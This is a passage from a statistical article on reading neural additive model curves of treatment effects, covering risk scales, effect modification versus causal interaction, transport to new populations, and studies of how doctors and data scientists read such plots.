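The reduction depends on the baseline because the effect on risk is

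$$\hat\tau(x) = \sigma\big(b(x) + d(x)\big) - \sigma\big(b(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $b(x)$ is the log-odds without treatment and $d(x)$ is the sum of the effect curves and their intercept. The baseline no longer cancels. A covariate with a flat effect curve can therefore be the strongest modifier of the effect on risk, if it strongly predicts death without treatment.

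The ATE can't be read from the intercept either. If half the patients have a 50% risk without treatment and half have a 5% risk, the shift of −1 reduces risk by 13 points on average, but by 11 points for a patient with the average log-odds. Getting the ATE requires calculating each patient's risk with and without treatment, then averaging the differences.

The Covid-19 curves by Agarwal and colleagues need similar caution, because the benefits shown are inputs to a separate risk model, not numbers of deaths prevented.

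Pseudo-outcomes also help here because, with deaths coded as 1 and survivals as 0, they measure differences in risk even if the first-stage models use log-odds. A NAM fitted to them without a link function has an intercept equal to the doubly robust risk difference. In the example, the intercept would be −13 points, and the curve of a covariate that separates the two groups would be at −10 for high-risk patients and +10 for low-risk ones. However, such a model could predict impossible values, such as a 5-point risk reduction for a patient with a 2% risk.

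### Two exact charts from the same data

Even when the curves add up exactly to the reported effect, they describe only the trained model. Agarwal and colleagues trained NAMs on the intensive-care data with either standard hidden units or ExU units, which respond very steeply to small changes in a covariate. The ExU models learned much jumpier curves, but both kinds predicted deaths about equally well, with an accuracy score of about 0.829. Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, but whether a doctor sees a jump or a gentle slope depends partly on the choice of unit, which the chart doesn't show.

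In the surface-B example, too, both charts describe their models exactly, but the step in $x_1$ is −0.33 in one and −0.78 in the other. To understand the difference, a reader would have to know that one group had hardly any untreated children and that only the second method gave those few a large weight.

So Agarwal and colleagues' wording is more accurate than Chen and colleagues'. A NAM's curves show how a trained model turns covariates into a prediction, but the ATE estimate also depends on who was in each arm, how much weight each person had, which estimator the analyst chose and when training stopped. The curves can therefore reproduce an estimate of 4 but can't explain why it is 4 and not 2.

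### Questions that an exact chart doesn't answer at sight

Some questions about the trained function itself are also hard to answer from its curves. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) ask which of a person's covariates are enough to guarantee a prediction. A set of covariates is a sufficient explanation if, when they are fixed at the person's values, changing the others within a chosen range cannot alter the prediction.

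A covariate can be enough to guarantee a positive estimated effect even where its centred curve is at zero. In the drug study, a woman with a severity of 3 has an estimated effect of 5 points. The centred curve of sex adds 1 point for her and the curve of severity adds nothing, so a reader going by the heights would conclude that only her sex matters. But her severity is enough to guarantee that the estimated effect is positive, since even a man with that severity gains 3 points. Her sex is not enough, because a woman with a severity of 9 has an estimated effect of −1.

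This happens because a height shows where a person is on a curve, while sufficiency depends on how far the curve could fall elsewhere. One can work out sufficiency on paper with two covariates, but with 25 one has to find the lowest point of every curve and check many combinations.

Bassan and colleagues use the additive structure to do this efficiently. Their algorithm calculates how far each curve can fall from the person's current value, ranks the covariates by that drop, and searches for the smallest number of top-ranked covariates that must stay fixed. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, checks each step. For credit-risk models, the smallest explanations contained about 4 of 20 covariates in one dataset and 6 of 23 in another.

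They also tried replacing the verifier's proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took about 5 to 7 seconds per explanation instead of 2 to 5 minutes, but only 31% and 25% of the explanations were sufficient. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to peaks and dips between the samples. But a thousand points along a single smooth curve should rarely miss a dip that matters, so a more likely cause is that the samples seldom land on the lowest points of several curves at once. Either way, looking at the plots is not a reliable substitute for the calculation.

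The method is for individual predictions, so it can't explain an ATE. Bassan and colleagues describe a version for numerical outputs that guarantees a prediction won't fall by more than a chosen amount, which would suit an estimated effect. The answer depends heavily on the range allowed for the other covariates. If severity can change by at most 2 points, the woman's estimated effect stays positive even if her sex changes too, so neither covariate has to be fixed. But a wide range can include combinations that no real patient has.

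## What may a decision-maker conclude from a curve?

Curves that add up to the reported effect can still lead to a bad decision. In the invented drug study, the curves can, under certain conditions, help a doctor estimate how much one patient would gain, a manager find out whether women or men benefit more, and another hospital predict its own average effect. A researcher who wants to know whether the drug would work better if patients were less ill when they started it needs a different kind of evidence.

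### One patient

For a woman with a severity of 1, the effect intercept and the heights of the two centred curves add up to $4 + 1 + 2 = 7$ points. Her estimated gain is 3 points above average, with 1 point coming from her sex and 2 from her low severity. Abad Martínez (2021), in *Interpretability for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation*, wants doctors to see which features make a treatment more or less effective for a patient than for the average person. The dissertation uses SHAP and similar tools to extract this information from ordinary neural networks, but with a NAM, a doctor can read it from the chart.

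The estimated effect of 7 should be reported with an interval, which a reader can't get by adding up the bands around the curves. In the version of the study with both a doctor's severity score and a nurse's rating, three fits divided the effect of severity differently. For a woman with a 1 on both, the doctor's curve is at 2, 0 or 4, and the nurse's is at 0, 2 or −2. Adding the two lowest heights and then the two highest gives a range from −2 to 6 for the sum of the curves. But the sum is 2 in every fit, so her estimated effect is always 7. The fits give different estimates only for the rare patients whose two ratings differ.

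The analyst therefore has to compute the interval separately for each patient. One way is to refit the model on several hundred resampled datasets, add up the intercept and the patient's curve heights in each refit, and report the range of the middle 95% of the totals. A printed chart can't provide these intervals, so a doctor would also need a small program. Like the bands around the curves, the interval is reliable only if the covariates don't interact.

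Even a perfect interval would describe a CATE, the average gain among women with a severity of 1. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of these women's scores with and without the drug, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a woman's two scores. The standard deviation of their individual effects is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}$$

We can estimate $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ from the data but not $\rho$, because nobody has both scores. If both standard deviations are 10 points, the standard deviation of the individual effects is 0 when $\rho = 1$, 10 when $\rho = 0.5$ and about 14 when $\rho = 0$. If $\rho = 0.5$ and the effects are normally distributed, about 24% of these women would do worse on the drug, although their average gain is 7 points. A doctor can tell the patient that women like her gain about 7 points on average, but can't promise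 her that gain.

### Women and men as groups

Suppose now that the women in the drug study have a mean severity of 5 and the men have a mean severity of 1. The overall mean is still 3, so the curves and the intercept stay as they were. The sex curve rises by 2 points from men to women, which looks like a clear statement that women benefit more. On average, though, they benefit less:

| | Women | Men |
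|---|---|---|
| Effect intercept | 4 | 4 |
| Height of the sex curve | +1 | −1 |
| Mean height of the severity curve | −2 | +2 |
| **Average estimated effect** | **3** | **5** |

The curve compares a woman with a man of the same severity. The group averages compare women as they are with men as they are, and the women in this study are sicker. In general, the average estimated effect among people with a given value of covariate $j$ is

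$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau(X) \mid X_j = x_j] = \hat\tau + \tilde d_j(x_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\tilde d_k(X_k) \mid X_j = x_j]$$

The panel for covariate $j$ shows only the middle term. The last term is zero if the covariates are independent, but if they aren't, it can outweigh the curve, as it does here.

The right comparison depends on what the reader knows about the patients. A doctor choosing between a woman and a man of equal severity should expect the woman to gain 2 points more. An official who must ration the drug by sex alone should expect more benefit from giving it to men. Suppose the side effects are as bad as losing 4 points. The drug is then worthwhile for the average man but not for the average woman, and an official who relied on the sex curve would conclude the opposite.

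Clinical trials often report average effects in subgroups, so a NAM's curve can slope the opposite way from a published subgroup result, and both can be right. An analyst can prevent confusion by adding the subgroup averages to the panel as dots. For the infant data, there could be one dot for babies up to 2,000 g and one for heavier babies. If the dots lie far from the curve even after the analyst subtracts the ATE from them, the lighter and heavier babies must also differ in other covariates that modify the effect.

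The comparison in the curve may also rest on little data. In the extreme case, every woman has a severity of 5 and every man has a severity of 1. An effect of $5.5 - 0.5x_2$, in which sex plays no part, then fits as well as $6 + 2x_1 - x_2$, since both give 3 for the women and 5 for the men. Only the second has a 2-point rise in the sex curve.

### Another population

Chen and colleagues write the ATE as the conditional effect averaged over the distribution of the covariates, $\tau = \int (\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x))\,dF(x)$. To get the average for a different population, one replaces $F$ with that population's distribution $G$. With a NAM, the conditional effect is the intercept plus the centred curves, so

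$$\hat\tau_G = \int \Big(\hat\tau + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \tilde d_j(x_j)\Big)\,dG(x) = \hat\tau + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \int \tilde d_j(x_j)\,dG_j(x_j)$$

where $G_j$ is the distribution of covariate $j$ by itself. The new ATE is the old one plus the means of the centred curves in the new population. For the hospital with 80% women and a mean severity of 2, this gives $4 + 0.6 + 1 = 5.6$, the same as centring the curves over its patients.

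The means of the covariates are enough here only because both curves are straight lines. If a curve bends, the hospital needs the whole distribution of that covariate. Suppose the severity curve were +1 up to a severity of 4 and −3 above it. At one hospital, every patient has a severity of 3, while at another, half the patients have a severity of 1 and half have a severity of 5. Both hospitals have a mean severity of 3, but the curve averages +1 at the first and −1 at the second. With the original mix of sexes, their ATEs would be 5 and 3.

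Using only the separate distributions can give the wrong average effect when covariates interact. In the two-covariate version of surface B, the infant benchmark with interactions, the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equally common and the true ATE was 4. In a new population where half the children still have $x_1 = 1$ and half still have $x_2 = 2$, the true average effect is 3.78 if these high values always occur together and 4.22 if they never do. The additive model gives 4.00 in both cases, because its estimate depends only on the separate distributions, which haven't changed.

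People with the same measured covariates must also respond in the same way, on average, in both places. This can fail when a measured covariate is correlated with an unmeasured one that changes the effect. Suppose the drug works better in lighter people, nobody recorded weight, and the women in the study were lighter than the men. The sex curve would then rise because of weight, and it would be too steep for a hospital where women and men weigh about the same. Cadei, Otchere and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Tokens to Policy* that a description like this can predict effects very well in the original setting and fail badly in a new one. They argue that no method can extrapolate reliably if some of the variation in effects comes from characteristics that the data don't capture.

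The new patients' values also need to lie within the range the study covered in both arms, because the curves extrapolate outside it.

Finally, the new ATE needs a new interval. An error in the slope of a centred curve doesn't affect the average in the original sample, where the curve averages zero whatever its slope, but it does in another population. Suppose the ATE and the severity curve's slope of −1 each have a standard error of 0.5. In a hospital with a mean severity of 5 instead of 3, the slope contributes a standard error of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ point. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the new ATE is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.1$ points, more than twice the original.

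### Changing the covariate

The severity curve falls by 1 point for each point of severity. Even if the curve is perfectly accurate, it doesn't show that a doctor could make the drug work better by lowering a patient's severity first, say with another medicine.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele drew the relevant distinction in 2009. With two levels of a covariate $X$, effect modification means that the treatment effect differs between people who actually have different values of it:

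$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = 1] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = 0]$$

Interaction, in VanderWeele's causal sense, involves setting both the treatment and the covariate. If $Y(a, x)$ is the outcome when someone sets the treatment to $a$ and the covariate to $x$, interaction means that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,1)] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y(1,0)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,0)]$$

(Elsewhere in the literature on additive models, "interaction" just means a term that depends on several covariates, so the word can confuse readers who know only one of the two senses.)

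The commentary *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* illustrates the difference with nutrition and type 2 diabetes. One question is whether better nutrition in adulthood helps people who were well fed as children more than people who weren't. Another is whether it would help people more if we had fed them better as children. The answers may differ because well-fed children tend to differ from other children in many ways besides their food. For some covariates, only the first kind of question is of practical interest. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* uses the example of whether attending weekly religious services has a different effect on people born in Australia than on people born in Egypt, which doesn't require imagining a change in where anyone was born.

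An effect curve describes effect modification. So far, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding has concerned who received the treatment. Interaction requires a similar assumption about the covariate, namely that severity is unrelated to anything else that changes how patients respond. According to *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of research focusing on California, adjusting for these other factors would be a mistake when studying effect modification, because they are part of what makes the groups respond differently. The review also found that researchers often don't clearly distinguish effect modification from interaction. Of 107 studies of race or ethnicity as an effect modifier, 23 described their approach only with terms such as "interaction" or "stratification".

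*Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* gives a similar warning about prediction models. NAMs are not causal models, and their plots don't show what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's fever or blood pressure. This warning is easier to forget with an effect curve because part of the chart is causal. If the assumptions hold, the model estimates what the drug does to patients with a severity of 5, but not how the drug's effect would change if those same patients had a severity of 3.

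Cadei and colleagues illustrate the danger with an anti-poverty programme that works better in places with a market. Satellite images show roads but not markets, and places with more roads are more likely to have a market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme raises income by 8 units in villages with a market and by 2 in villages without one. Suppose also that 80% of villages with good roads have a market, compared with 20% of other villages. The average effect is then $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8$ units in villages with good roads and 3.2 in other villages.

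If nobody recorded markets, a NAM's effect curve for roads would rise by 3.6 units, and an official might build roads to improve the programme's effect. But building a road to a village without a market would leave the effect there at 2. If the data did include markets, the road curve should be flat, because the model fits all the curves together and markets would already account for the variation in the effect. A reader can't tell from the road curve alone which situation produced it.

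The road curve is still useful for deciding where to run the programme next, as long as roads and markets remain correlated. Choosing whom to treat requires only that the covariate predicts the effect.

More data don't solve the problem. Cadei and colleagues describe a "power paradox": as a study grows, simple tests find more and more covariates that truly modify the effect without driving it. Their method, NEXIS, adds one candidate at a time, choosing the one that explains the most about how the effect varies, given those already chosen. At the end, it drops any that have become redundant. They applied it to a Ugandan programme that gave cash grants to randomly chosen youth groups, with 170 candidates from surveys and satellite images. For two outcomes, 71 and 45 candidates passed a simple test, but NEXIS kept only three and one, respectively.

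In a second programme, in Ghana, 18 of 167 candidates passed the simple test and NEXIS kept two, seasonal waterways and dense forest. In communities with seasonal waterways, the estimated effect of the cash was several times the average. Cadei and colleagues suggest that farmers near water could invest the money in irrigated crops, but they treat this as a hypothesis to check in the field. The method can identify only the drivers that its data capture, and it relies on strong assumptions about how well the features extracted from the images represent them. So digging a channel to a dry village might not increase the programme's effect there.

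The clearest way to find out whether lowering severity would make the drug work better is a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo and, independently, to the severity-lowering medicine or a second placebo. If the drug helped more among patients who got the severity-lowering medicine, that would be evidence the severity curve can't provide.

### How people read such plots

Much of this assumes that readers understand the axes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with data scientists, who should find such plots easier than most people do. They observed 11 at work and surveyed another 197. Some participants used plots from a generalized additive model, and others used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model.

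For the observation study, Kaur and colleagues hid faults in an income dataset. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions spike at that value. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One who saw the spike in the additive model's plot said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of six such problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

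When the survey asked participants to describe the vertical axis of the single-covariate plots, only 1.9% did so accurately, and another 7.5% were partly right. Nearly half (47.6%) didn't understand it at all, and many of the rest repeated its label, which was "Score" or "Shap value". These figures combine the users of both tools. The share who described the axis accurately may be higher among users of the additive model, who answered questions about the plots more accurately than users of SHAP. Even so, a vague label on an effect curve would probably confuse many doctors.

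Doctors did better in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020). Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction and then reviewed eight plots from a model of deaths in intensive care. They read values off the plots correctly 91% of the time. They also correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the plots, such as "a breathing rate of about 20 goes with the lowest risk". Guessing would have given about 50%.

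The doctors then had to decide which of the eight plots to keep in the model. They barely agreed, even though four of the plots had been picked because they contradicted medical knowledge. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Hegselmann and colleagues think that some doctors were willing to include doubtful plots and treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only what matched their knowledge. A doctor's review of effect curves may therefore depend as much on that doctor's willingness to accept doubtful plots as on the curves themselves.

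The shape of a curve also affects how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that 144 plots required. The number of peaks and dips in a plot explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. The researchers removed the context from the axes, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether people understood what the curves meant. They also excluded 26 of the 83 people they recruited for failing a five-question test on reading line graphs, so ordinary readers may struggle more. Smoother curves would take less effort to read, but smoothing a curve for that reason could remove a real jump.

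The most recent of these studies appears in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the 2026 paper that gives a covariate several curves instead of adding heatmaps. Its 25 participants had to work out how predicted bicycle rentals change with the hour. They answered only 54% of the questions correctly with the curves, and 34% with the heatmaps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%. The researchers did not balance the order of the two displays, so practice may explain part of the difference.

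None of these four studies tested curves of a treatment effect. Such curves are probably harder to read than prediction curves, because the height is a difference between two predictions and the zero line doesn't mean "no effect". A useful test would give doctors a chart and ask them for one patient's effect, the average effect among women, and whether lowering severity would help. Existing software for showing effects to decision-makers could serve as a starting point. *CSTEapp* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive app for covariate-specific effect curves and uses data from the same HIV trial that Caron and colleagues analysed. *XplainAct* (2025) describes a visual tool for exploring individual effects within subgroups.

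### What to put in the figure

The ATE and its interval belong on the same page as the curves. In the severity panel, the analyst can also draw a dashed line at −4, the negative of the ATE. The curve crosses this line at a severity of 7, where the estimated effect reaches zero for patients whose other covariates make an average contribution.

The vertical axis needs units, such as points on the recovery scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, it also needs a label showing whether the effect is a difference in risk, a ratio or a change in log-odds. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that whether a covariate modifies an effect can depend on this choice. For example, if a drug halves everyone's risk of death, a chart of risk ratios is flat, but a chart of risk differences shows a bigger effect in patients at higher risk.

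The caption should name the population over which the analyst centred the curves, because that determines where zero is. The panel should also show how many people there are at each covariate value. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which uses additive models to study genetic sequences, puts a grey histogram under each curve and advises readers to check how many sequences support each change in the curve's shape. An effect curve needs one histogram per arm. There isn't much evidence yet that doctors use such information, since Hegselmann and colleagues left histograms and confidence intervals out of their test to keep it simple.

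A caption for the severity panel, with invented numbers for the sample and the interval, might read:

The curve shows how many points a patient's severity adds to or subtracts from the drug's average effect, which is 4 points on the recovery scale (95% interval 2.5 to 5.5). Zero marks the average contribution of severity among all 400 patients, not the absence of a drug effect. The dashed line marks a total effect of zero for a patient who is average in other respects. Bars at the top count treated patients, and bars at the bottom count untreated ones. The curve compares patients who are alike on the other covariates, so it does not show what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's severity.
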